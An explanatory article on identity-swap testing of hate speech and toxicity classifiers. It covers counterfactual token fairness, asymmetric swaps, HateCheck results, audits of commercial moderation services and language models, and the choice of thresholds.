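An identity swap replaces the group named in a text with another group and leaves the rest unchanged. Some swaps preserve the correct label and others reverse it, so a tester has to know which kind each swap is before counting a changed prediction as a failure.

Researchers began comparing groups in this way because early classifiers reacted to group names. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to recognise toxic comments, using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.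 About one comment in ten was toxic, so probably more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Heterosexual" was no more common in toxic comments than in others.

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms and wrote harmless templates, such as "[IDENTITY] people are just like everyone else", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [IDENTITY]". Filling the slots produced 77,000 cases, half of them toxic. A tester can compare a classifier's error rate on cases containing "gay" with its error rate on the whole set.

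The templates test for toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. "I am a [IDENTITY] person and I hate your guts and think you suck" is toxic whichever term fills the slot, but it insults the reader rather than the group, so it would be non-hateful under HateCheck's definition. Anyone who reuses the templates to test a hate speech classifier has to check the labels first.

### Counterfactual token fairness

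*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) turned this comparison into a definition, called counterfactual token fairness, that applies to any text containing an identity term. A counterfactual is a version of the text that names a different group, and a token is a word or part of a word that the classifier reads as one unit.

The swap function Φ maps a text x to Φ(x), the set of all its swapped versions. For each pair of terms on the list, Φ replaces every occurrence of each term with the other, so "gay and straight couples" becomes "straight and gay couples". If the text contains neither term, that pair produces no swapped version.

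If f(x) is the classifier's score for x, the classifier is fair in this sense when every text x and every swapped version x′ satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

This is the tolerance rule for label-preserving edits, with ε as the tolerance, and every swap has to meet it. To measure how far a classifier falls short, Garg and colleagues average the differences:

counterfactual gap of x = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

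The gap for a dataset is the average gap over all texts that have a swapped version. The table applies the formula to five sentences that Garg and colleagues scored with an ordinary toxicity classifier, and it treats the five terms as the whole list.

| Text | Score | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.780 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.420 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.345 |
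| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.390 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.405 |

For the first sentence, the four differences are 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, which average 0.78. The average gap over all five sentences is about 0.47. With a tolerance of 0.1, only one of the ten possible pairs, "straight" and "Christian", passes.

A large gap doesn't identify which score is wrong. "Some people are straight" has a larger gap than "Some people are Muslim", although its score of 0.02 is sensible for a harmless sentence and the other sentence's 0.46 is too high. The formula also discards the direction of each difference. *Lost in Moderation* keeps the direction by subtracting the marginalised group's score from the dominant group's, so a negative result means the classifier scored the sentence about the marginalised group as more hateful.

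A small gap also doesn't mean that the scores are right. One of the classifiers that Garg and colleagues retrained gave the gay, straight, Jewish and Muslim sentences the same score, 0.61. The gap among them is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would flag all four. Detecting this requires gold labels, as it does with other invariance tests.

To choose the tolerance, a tester needs to know roughly how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to group identity. In an example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Katy Perry" at 0.80 and "I hate Taylor Swift" at 0.74. The two singers share a gender and race, so neither can explain the difference. A tester could measure the usual variation by swapping names or terms within one group, then set the tolerance above it.

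Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model as fair only if its output stays exactly the same when the sensitive attribute changes. Under this rule, some of the random variation in a model's answers would count as unfairness.

### Swaps that change the correct label

The gap in scores measures unfairness only if the original and the swapped version deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues call the exceptions asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" uses the name of a group as an insult, while "That's so straight" doesn't. A classifier should score the first sentence higher, but the difference still adds to its gap.

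Stereotypes cause the same problem when they fit only one group. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hateful sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" preserves the label, but replacing it with "women" does not, because the demand no longer makes sense as an attack on the group.

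A swap is also asymmetric if the definition protects only one of the two groups, such as Muslims but not landlords. This is easy to overlook when a list of terms comes from another project. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) includes ideology among its categories of social groups. Political ideology is not a protected category in HateCheck, so replacing a religious group with a political one would reverse the label of many hateful sentences.

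To limit the number of swaps that reverse the label, Garg and colleagues concentrated on texts that people had labelled non-toxic. Suppose a sentence is toxic about one group on a list of 50 and harmless about the other 49. All 49 possible swaps reverse the label if the tester starts from the toxic version, but only one does if the tester starts from a harmless version. Harmless versions rarely occur in real comments, because people are more likely to write such a sentence about the group it stereotypes.

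Their measurements fit this reasoning. In templates written so that the choice of group would not matter, the ordinary classifier's gap was 0.18 for non-toxic sentences and 0.06 for toxic ones. In real comments, the gap was larger for toxic comments (0.24) than for non-toxic ones (0.14). In a toxic template, words such as "hate" can push the score close to 1 whichever group the sentence names. In real toxic comments, the toxicity more often depends on which group is mentioned. Some of the 0.24 gap may still be bias, because the gap includes both justified and unjustified differences.

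The heuristic has exceptions. A harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when the swap turns the phrase into "white power", the slogan of a racist movement. Because the test uses only harmless texts, it can find only false positives. A classifier that caught "I hate Muslims" but missed "I hate women" would pass. Finding that fault requires hateful sentences that stay hateful whichever group they name, such as those from HateCheck's templates.

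### Why equal scores can protect groups unequally

Suppose a developer adjusts a classifier until "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" receive the same score. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags the second sentence even though it is harmless. Otherwise, the first sentence stays up and harms gay people.

Garg and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a classifier to give swapped texts similar scores. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric swaps, meaning that their toxicity depended on the group they named. The new classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, but none of these had asymmetric swaps. Training for similar scores therefore seems to have removed some information the classifier needed.

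It is harder to decide whether two sentences that both break the rules should receive equal scores. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype, so assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist is worse than assuming the same of an atheist. They point out that relative harm matters even if both posts are unacceptable, because moderation decisions are often about how far to escalate a post and how much human oversight it needs.

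Bauer and colleagues take the opposite view of a similar pair, holding that a fair classifier should treat "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" as equally hateful. Under a definition that protects everyone's national origin, both sentences deserve the same label. But they may deserve different scores if the platform uses scores to decide which posts its staff should review first. In that case the tester can require equal labels and allow the scores to differ. A tester who required nearly equal scores would be assuming that the two sentences are equally harmful, and the platform may disagree.

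### Templates, word substitution and rewriting

Templates offer the most control, as long as their meaning doesn't depend on which group is named. Bauer and colleagues combined 34 short Dutch templates, with meanings such as "hug [IDENTITY]" and "destroy [IDENTITY]", with 85 identity terms to produce 2,890 cases. But few real posts are so short or have so little context. A classifier may classify "hug Muslims" correctly and still react to the word "Muslim" in a long comment about school uniforms.

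Substituting words in real posts preserves that context, but a program that works from a word list swaps words regardless of what they mean in a given sentence. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, note that it can turn "white house" into "black house". Bauer and colleagues' substitutions changed "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". One of their methods also made nonsense of a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", by replacing "black" with "white". Further errors arise because some Dutch words for a nationality serve as both noun and adjective.

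Many posts contain more than one clue to the group they mention. Replacing one word in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", when the natural counterpart would be "Jews go to temple". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) proposes changing all the identity terms in a text together. This helps when a text uses several terms from the list of identity terms, but the list may not include places of worship or people's names.

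Using real posts also introduces imbalance. *Lost in Moderation* used 25,738 pairs made from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 made from posts in HateXplain, where annotators had labelled 85% of the posts containing the chosen terms for marginalised groups as hate speech. That left relatively few harmless posts, which are the least likely to produce asymmetric swaps.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to remove bad substitutions automatically. They used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how probable each sentence was and kept a swapped version only if it was at least as probable as the original. They expected a stereotype to become less probable when attached to another group. Annotators from the research team then judged which of two swaps better preserved the sentence, and they agreed with the model 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In Dutch, the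 same kind of filter let through ungrammatical sentences and the phrase "coming out as young". A probable sentence can also have a different label from the original, so the labels still need to be checked.

A language model can rewrite the whole text instead. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tried to remove every reference to Islam from 200 non-toxic comments, whether or not another group took its place. They compared rewriting by Google's language model LaMDA with deleting listed words, substituting Christian equivalents, and using a sentence-varying tool called Polyjuice. They excluded toxic comments because a slur was often the only toxic part, and removing it would have changed the label.

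Three of the researchers rated the results. They counted a version as usable if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, kept its label and stayed reasonably close in meaning to the original. The table gives percentages of the versions each method produced.

| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6 | 87.6 | 33.0 |
| Word substitution | 96.5 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
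| Polyjuice | 71.2 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| LaMDA rewriting | 95.7 | 71.1 | 62.3 |

Substitution did best here partly because many Islamic terms have an obvious Christian equivalent. On comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, substitution and rewriting did about equally well, with 35% to 51% of versions usable, though the researchers tried substitution on only 20 comments per topic. One difficulty was that people usually name the majority group only to contrast it with the minority. Most people would just write "athletes", so "cisgender athletes" still brings up the debate about transgender athletes.

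Rewriting can change several clues consistently. For example, LaMDA turned a comment about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men. But rewriting can also change too much. In another comment, "born transgender" became "born left-handed", which preserves the label but replaces a disputed subject with an uncontroversial one. If a classifier scores the two versions differently, the tester can't tell whether the group or the controversy caused the difference. Bauer and colleagues had a similar problem when a language model replaced the colours of a Dutch football club with terms for levels of education.

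The choice of method also affected how biased a classifier appeared. Among usable versions, Perspective's average toxicity score fell by 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after rewriting and 0.17 after deletion. Fryer and colleagues suggest that substitution reveals less bias because the text is still about religion, and Perspective may associate all religions with toxicity. That is plausible, but the averages cover different sets of comments because each method failed on different comments. A fairer comparison would use only comments for which all the methods produced a usable version.

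### Choosing terms and comparison groups

A tester should begin with the groups that the definition of hate speech protects, then find out which of them are targets in the country concerned. Bauer and colleagues included Moroccans, a large minority in the Netherlands whom a translated English list would have missed, and left out Sikhs, who appear on English lists but are seldom a target of Dutch hate speech.

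Each group needs several ordinary terms, because a classifier may react to one but not another. *Lost in Moderation* used 34 pairs of neutral terms for eight marginalised groups, including "woman", "women" and "female" for one group. It reports that Dixon and colleagues' templates contain no examples about disability, yet their results include the terms "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". The 34 pairs probably didn't include those words. The tester should also look up each term in a sample of real posts to find its other meanings. Slurs belong in separate tests, because replacing a neutral term with a slur changes more than the group.

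The comparison group should normally come from the same category, such as another religion. Dorner and colleagues showed nine crowd workers pairs of texts that swapped men with women, Christians with Muslims, or black people with white people. The majority wanted equal treatment for 94% to 98% of pairs, depending on how the researchers had made the swaps. The share was 79% in a random sample from a larger pool that also contained swaps between categories. The workers answered a slightly different question for that sample, but the examples suggest that the categories mattered. When "You boys" became "You Hindus" in a remark about fishing on vacation, annotators often read the new version as mockery.

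Comparing each group with a dominant one shows the direction of the bias, but averaging the gaps between all pairs of groups can hide that bias. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a score of 0.98 when it names gay people and 0.02 when it names any of 49 other groups. The average gap between pairs is only about 0.04, so the tester should also report results for each group. Where the grammar allows, including a version that names no group helps detect a classifier that overreacts to a whole category.

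People should then decide which swaps to exclude before they see the classifier's answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a swap asymmetric because the classifier failed it. Each pair needs more than one opinion. Dorner and colleagues rechecked 500 pairs that a single worker had marked as deserving equal treatment, choosing the pairs their own model was least certain about. After two more workers had voted, the majority wanted different treatment for 47% of them.

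It may help to ask first whether the two groups differ in a way that matters to the sentence, then whether the label should change. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) found that separating these steps improved the fairness decisions of ten language models. It explains that models asked to do both at once fall back on treating all groups alike. A tester who screens swaps by asking a language model both questions at once therefore risks keeping asymmetric swaps.

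Swaps excluded from the gap calculation can still be useful as ordinary test cases. The tester gives "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" their own gold labels and checks whether the classifier distinguishes them.

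## What identity swaps have found in moderation systems

HateCheck's templates put each of seven groups into the same sentences, so a classifier that protects the groups equally should score about the same for each. Every group has 421 template cases, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. The table shows the percentage of these cases that each classifier labelled correctly when Röttger and colleagues ran the suite. BERT A and BERT B are again the same model, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets.

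| Group | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

BERT A's error rate for women was more than twice its rate for any other group. It labelled only 147 of the 421 cases about women correctly, so it missed at least 178 of the 325 hateful ones, or 55%. BERT B did worst on disabled people, missing at least 52% of the hateful sentences about them. The two models differ only in the tweets used for fine-tuning, so the difference between their weak points probably comes from that data.

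The 1.2-point spread in Perspective's scores is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. A classifier that flagged every sentence would get 77% right for every group, so Perspective's 80% is a modest result. Accuracy could also be equal even if Perspective flagged sentences about one group more readily, because it would catch more hate but wrongly flag more harmless sentences. SiftNinja's scores are close together because it flagged almost nothing, and labelling every sentence harmless would have scored 23% for every group.

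HateCheck has no matching sentences about men, straight people or Christians. A classifier that wrongly flagged harmless sentences equally often for all seven groups HateCheck covers would therefore look fair.

### Five commercial services compared with dominant groups

*Lost in Moderation* tested five moderation services that companies can connect to their own software: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. It ran the tests in spring 2024 and repeated them that summer, with consistent results. The tests replaced 34 neutral terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant groups, both in short templates and in posts from HateXplain.

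All five services gave higher average hate scores to sentences about LGBTQIA+ people than to the same sentences about straight people. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for "LGBTQIA+". An increase of 0.24 could raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.40 to 0.64, above a threshold of 0.50.

Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, which was against Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's had the weakest. The differences for women and black people were small. Sentences about Latino people usually scored lower than the versions about white people.

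These differences depend on the comparison group as well as the marginalised one. In one example, averaged over the five services, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31 and the version with "white" scored 0.33, while "Being female is fun" scored 0.16 and the version with "male" scored 0.18. The swap test therefore gives the same result for both marginalised groups, a score 0.02 lower than the comparison group's, although the sentence about being Black scored almost twice as high as the one about being female. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.12 lower than the version with "white", but this may be because the services score "white" too high, not because they score "Asian" too low.

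Another problem with the Latino comparisons is that replacing "latina" with "white woman" and "latino" with "white man" could add an explicit mention of gender. Only 45 HateXplain pairs concerned Latino people. Even fewer, 31, concerned disability, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about disabled people.

Differences were generally smaller on hateful text, where Amazon's bias against Muslims and Jews disappeared. The researchers point out that hostile words may already have pushed the score close to its maximum, so the result doesn't prove that Amazon's service treats the groups equally once a sentence is hateful.

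Some of the hateful pairs were also asymmetric. One HateXplain post claimed that Jews run the government, and the swapped version made the same claim about Christians. The original repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a service could have good reason to score it higher. Of the 4,140 HateXplain pairs about Muslims, 97% were hateful, which left only about 120 harmless pairs to test for false positives.

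Google's service had wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims in existing datasets, yet the swaps revealed no large bias against them. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" caused the false positives. The templates couldn't reveal this because they contained only one term for Muslims.

### How far systems disagree about the same sentence

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared a wider range of systems and groups. It tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The 125 group terms included religions, races, occupations, political camps and slurs.

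A program built each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", a group, a hostile phrase and an optional ending. The phrases ranged from "are too sensitive" to "are a plague on society". The endings ranged from vague demands to act to calls for extermination. This gave 7,668 sentences per group and 958,500 in total. (Fasching and Lelkes mention 55 hostile phrases, but their totals imply 54.)

Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was above 0.2. This is a wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

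Much of that spread could reflect differences in strictness or in what the scores mean. The moderation services returned a confidence score for whether a text was hateful, while the language models rated how severe the hate was from 1 to 10. A mild but clearly hateful insult could therefore get a high confidence score and a low severity rating.

Comparing two groups within the same system removes most of this problem, because the test sentences are the same for both groups. The table gives this comparison for six of the seven systems.

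| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

OpenAI's service scored the two groups very differently, while Mistral's scored them almost the same. OpenAI's lower score for "woke people" fits HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which doesn't count political groups as protected, but a platform that also bans threats against unprotected groups might prefer Mistral's scoring.

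The study measures disagreement between systems better than it measures their errors, because its sentences have no gold labels confirmed by annotators. "Some Christians are criminals" would be true of any large group and doesn't necessarily express hostility. "Need to go back to where they came from" is a familiar attack on immigrants but makes little sense when aimed at Baby Boomers. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' answers with people's judgements.

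Fasching and Lelkes also examined the score at which each system started flagging sentences. The two moderation services seemed to use the same threshold for every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's. The four language models' thresholds varied by group. Mistral Large's, for example, was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians. A few of the estimates are doubtful. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence with certain slurs, which leaves hardly any unflagged sentences for estimating a threshold. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with pejorative terms.

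Scores for praise also varied between systems. Most gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. For praise of Ku Klux Klan members, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. A platform that bans support for racist organisations would want the higher score, so Mistral's scores aren't clearly false positives.

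When positive sentences contained slurs for black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. A platform that switched from one to the other could change how it moderates such sentences without changing its written rules.

Differences in prompts probably don't explain why the language models disagree. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model's answers were consistent across prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9.

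### Within-template excess error

Wang and Song returned to HateCheck's templates, whose labels annotators had confirmed, and measured each group's disadvantage separately for hateful and harmless sentences. Their measure, within-template excess error, compares the error on one group with the average error on the other groups in the same template:

excess error of a group = average over templates of (error for the group − average error for the other groups)

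An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The toy example below has four hateful templates and three groups.

| Hateful template | Women | Muslims | Immigrants | Women's error minus the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't stand [IDENTITY]." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| "[IDENTITY] are useless." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| "I haet [IDENTITY]." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "[IDENTITY] deserve no respect." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

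The last column averages 0.375, so the classifier misses hate against women 37.5 percentage points more often than identically worded hate against the other groups. The misspelled sentence adds nothing to this figure because the classifier missed it for every group.

The measure only compares groups with one another, so immigrants have an excess error of zero here even though the classifier missed half of the hateful sentences about them. The excess errors of all groups add up to zero, so a large positive figure for one group pushes the others' figures down. A tester should therefore report the plain error rates as well.

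When every group appears in every template, the result equals a simple difference between averages. In the example, the classifier missed 75% of the sentences about women and an average of 37.5% for the other two groups, a difference of 37.5 points. Restricting the comparison to shared templates, rather than subtracting, is what protects against misleading comparisons. Because the result is a simple difference, the 2021 results can be converted to the same measure. BERT A's excess error for women was 36 points across hateful and harmless templates combined, and BERT B's for disabled people was 30 points.

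### Newer models still miss more hate against women

In their September 2026 tests, Wang and Song prompted each of the four language models for a label, a confidence score and a short reason. The table gives excess errors in percentage points. The last column gives the share of hateful templates where changing the group changed the model's answer.

| Model | Women: excess misses | Immigrants: excess misses | Women: excess false positives | Answer depended on group |
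|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 2.9 | −0.3 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9% |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women. Eight of these expressed strong dislike, such as "I really can't stand women like you", and nine had altered spellings. If all 32 came from the shared templates, Hy4 missed about 10% of the hateful sentences about women and an average of about 1.5% of those about each other group.

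The evidence of excess misses is strong for Hy4 and DeepSeek, whose 95% intervals run from 5.4 to 11.2 points and from 2.3 to 6.6 points. It is less convincing for GLM, whose interval starts at 0.4. Wang and Song calculated excess errors for every combination of four models, seven groups and two kinds of error, which gives 56 intervals. Even if no model treated any group differently, about three of these would exclude zero by chance.

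Wang and Song present the result as showing that the weakness found in 2021 persists. The gap is in the same direction but smaller. When hateful and harmless templates are combined, as in the 2021 results, Hy4's excess error for women is about 6 points, compared with 36 for BERT A. MiniMax shows no clear gap, so a language model can largely avoid the problem.

Swapping identities only in harmless sentences would not have revealed this weakness, because DeepSeek had no excess false positives for women and Hy4 had slightly fewer for women than for the other groups. In *Lost in Moderation*, Amazon's service had the opposite pattern, with a bias on harmless text but none on hateful text.

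### Why most false-positive gaps shrank

Across HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. This gap may overstate GLM's bias against mentions of black people, because the test was harder for that group than for some others. Most of the statements GLM wrongly flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, and not for Muslims or immigrants.

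In the 96 harmless templates that all groups share, GLM's excess for black people fell to 3.6 points. These templates contain no reclaimed slurs, so such slurs can't explain the remainder, although Wang and Song's wording suggests that they do. The remainder may be due to chance, since its interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points and so starts close to zero. With only 96 templates, each sentence about black people that GLM wrongly flags adds about one point.

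False positives for gay people were also concentrated in reclaimed slurs and in harmless words that look like slurs. The gap shrinks in a controlled comparison, but this makes little difference to the affected users. If a platform removes reclaimed slurs, black and gay users lose a kind of post that has no equivalent among Muslim users. The controlled comparison matters mainly for fixing GLM. A developer who saw only the 10.4% might try to make it less sensitive to the word "black", even though most of the errors came from its handling of slurs.

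### When hostility to women becomes personal dislike

To find out why the models missed hate against women, Wang and Song compared the models' explanations for different versions of the same template. Hy4's explanation for "I really can't stand women like you" described the sentence as personal dislike of one individual. When the sentence named trans people instead, the explanation described it as hateful because it expressed aversion to them as a group.

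A program searched the reasons for wording that mentioned a protected group or characteristic, and for wording that denied the text targeted a group or treated it as a personal matter. Wang and Song counted a contrast when the reason for the missed sentence about women used the second kind of wording and the reason for a correctly flagged version used the first. They found this in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6. MiniMax missed only two templates, and neither showed a contrast.

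The different verdicts explain part of this contrast. A model that labels a sentence harmless has to give a reason why it isn't hate speech, and "it doesn't target a group" is an obvious one. Missed sentences about other groups are a better comparison. Hy4 missed sentences about immigrants in 15 templates, and its reasons contained a denial or personalisation in 60% of them, not far below the 73% for women. The wording therefore isn't specific to women, although Hy4 also described some attacks on immigrants as comments on immigration policy.

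The search patterns may also have made the finding more likely, because one of them counts "toward a woman" as personalisation but has no equivalent for a Muslim or an immigrant.

A language model can give plausible reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Wang and Song accept this and treat the reasons only as the model's stated criteria. These criteria still matter if human moderators read them, because a moderator who is told that a post is only a personal quarrel may be less likely to overrule the model.

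HateCheck's annotators confirmed as hateful both "I really am just going to murder that woman" and the version with "that trans person", but the models might have a defensible reason for treating the two differently. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic, so a reader could take the first sentence as a threat against one person for unknown reasons but suspect hatred of trans people in the second. This argument doesn't cover "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 missed and which plainly attacks the whole group.

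Another swap could test the explanation. If Hy4 misses "I can't stand women like you" because the sentence seems to be about one person, it should flag "I can't stand women". If it misses both, the stated reason is probably not the cause.

### An added definition didn't close the gap

Wang and Song next checked whether the models lacked a clear rule. They repeated all 2,947 cases from the shared templates with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the instructions. That definition lists sex among the protected characteristics.

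Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's stayed almost the same, at 1.5. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the definition may still have had an effect. The interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points, which would almost eliminate its gap, to a rise of 0.5. There is clearer evidence that a gap remained, since the new intervals for Hy4 and DeepSeek are both above zero.

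A model can cite a definition of hate speech and still apply it unevenly, as DeepSeek did. It did not label the threat to murder "that woman" as hate speech, and the reason it gave was that the threat did not target her for belonging to a protected group. Given the same definition, it labelled the threat as hate speech for all six other groups.

The definition made Hy4 perform worse on sentences about immigrants. Its excess misses rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a statistically significant change. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and the reason given in its output was that the definition did not list immigrants. That is a literal reading of the list, which includes national origin but not immigration status.

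Wang and Song conclude that models follow the omissions in a definition but resist what it explicitly includes. The result for immigrants comes from one model, so it's weak support for a general rule. It does suggest that any definition in a model's instructions should name every group the policy protects, and that the swaps should then be rerun to see whether the new wording has reduced protection for another group.

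### Do the results apply to other models?

Wang and Song tested four models, all from Chinese companies, on English sentences. Their results can't establish how current models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI treat hate against women. Google's BERT has the same weakness, and an earlier study that Wang and Song cite found it in GPT-3.5, so it isn't limited to Chinese models. It also varies among Chinese models, as MiniMax's result shows.

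Fasching and Lelkes's figures cover GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they can't fill the gap because their average for gender combines women with other groups and with slurs, and both models are now old. Someone would have to run the 421 templates on the newer models.

### Which audited services are still running?

Several of the commercial services have changed or are about to close. Perspective is available only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, is a different product, so audit results for Content Moderator don't apply to it.

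Amazon's toxicity detection remains available. AWS closes three other features to new customers in *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, but still documents toxicity detection in *DetectToxicContent*. It is unclear whether the Google moderation model audited in 2024 is still in use, because Google Cloud's notice on *Cloud Natural Language API v1beta1* announces only the end of an old test version.

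OpenAI's free moderation service now runs a model called omni-moderation-latest. *Lost in Moderation* tested an earlier model from the text-moderation family, which OpenAI lists as deprecated. Fasching and Lelkes tested omni-moderation-latest, but that name can refer to a newer version over time, so their results may not describe the current service either.

Perspective's closure also affects the many researchers who have used its scores to measure toxicity in other systems and on platforms. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, draw lessons from the closure for research that relied on the API. From January 2027, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check the nearly equal scores in HateCheck's table by rerunning the sentences through Perspective.

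## Running the suite and reading the scores

Running a test suite is cheap. Paschalides and colleagues paid about $1.18 per thousand HateCheck cases to test GPT-6 Sol, or about $4.40 for the whole suite. Sending the cases one at a time took roughly an hour and a half. It is harder to decide which answers count as "hateful" and how much to conclude from a score.

### Matching a system's answers to the suite's labels

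Few systems return exactly the two labels a suite uses. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's "identity attack" score because its description, which covers hateful comments about someone's identity, is close to HateCheck's definition. They counted all three of SiftNinja's grades of hate (mild, bad and severe) as hateful, so a different cut-off could not have raised the share of hateful cases SiftNinja caught above 9%.

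The tweets used to train the two BERT models had extra labels, such as "offensive" and "abusive", which Röttger and colleagues merged into the non-hateful class. If they had merged "offensive" with "hateful" instead, the models would have learned to flag ordinary insults as hateful, which HateCheck counts as an error.

Newer systems differ in how much the tester can adjust. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), OpenAI's moderation model returns a separate score for each category in a fixed list, while Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. A tester can give ShieldGemma HateCheck's definition of hate speech, but has to choose among the existing categories when using OpenAI's model.

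Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, compared a classifier built for the Singapore government with other moderation systems. They mapped every system's categories to six kinds of harm and counted a text as unsafe if any relevant score exceeded 0.5. That rule suits a general safety filter, but in a hate speech suite it can produce an error when a system correctly recognises "I will hurt you" as a threat, because the threat doesn't target a protected group. HateCheck has 127 non-hateful cases that abuse individuals or unprotected groups. A classifier that flagged all of them but labelled every other case correctly would lose about 5.5 points of balanced accuracy.

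### Choosing a threshold

A tester should choose the threshold on labelled texts outside the suite, because a score from a threshold tuned on the suite partly reflects how well that threshold fits those particular cases. Paschalides and colleagues set aside 200 labelled texts for each dataset, tried every classifier score among them as a threshold, and kept the one with the highest macro F1. On one dataset, this raised the macro F1 of the small open model Qwen3.5-4B from 67.4 to 71.8 on the test texts. On another, it lowered macro F1 from 71.9 to 70.9, so a threshold that suits 200 texts does not always suit the rest.

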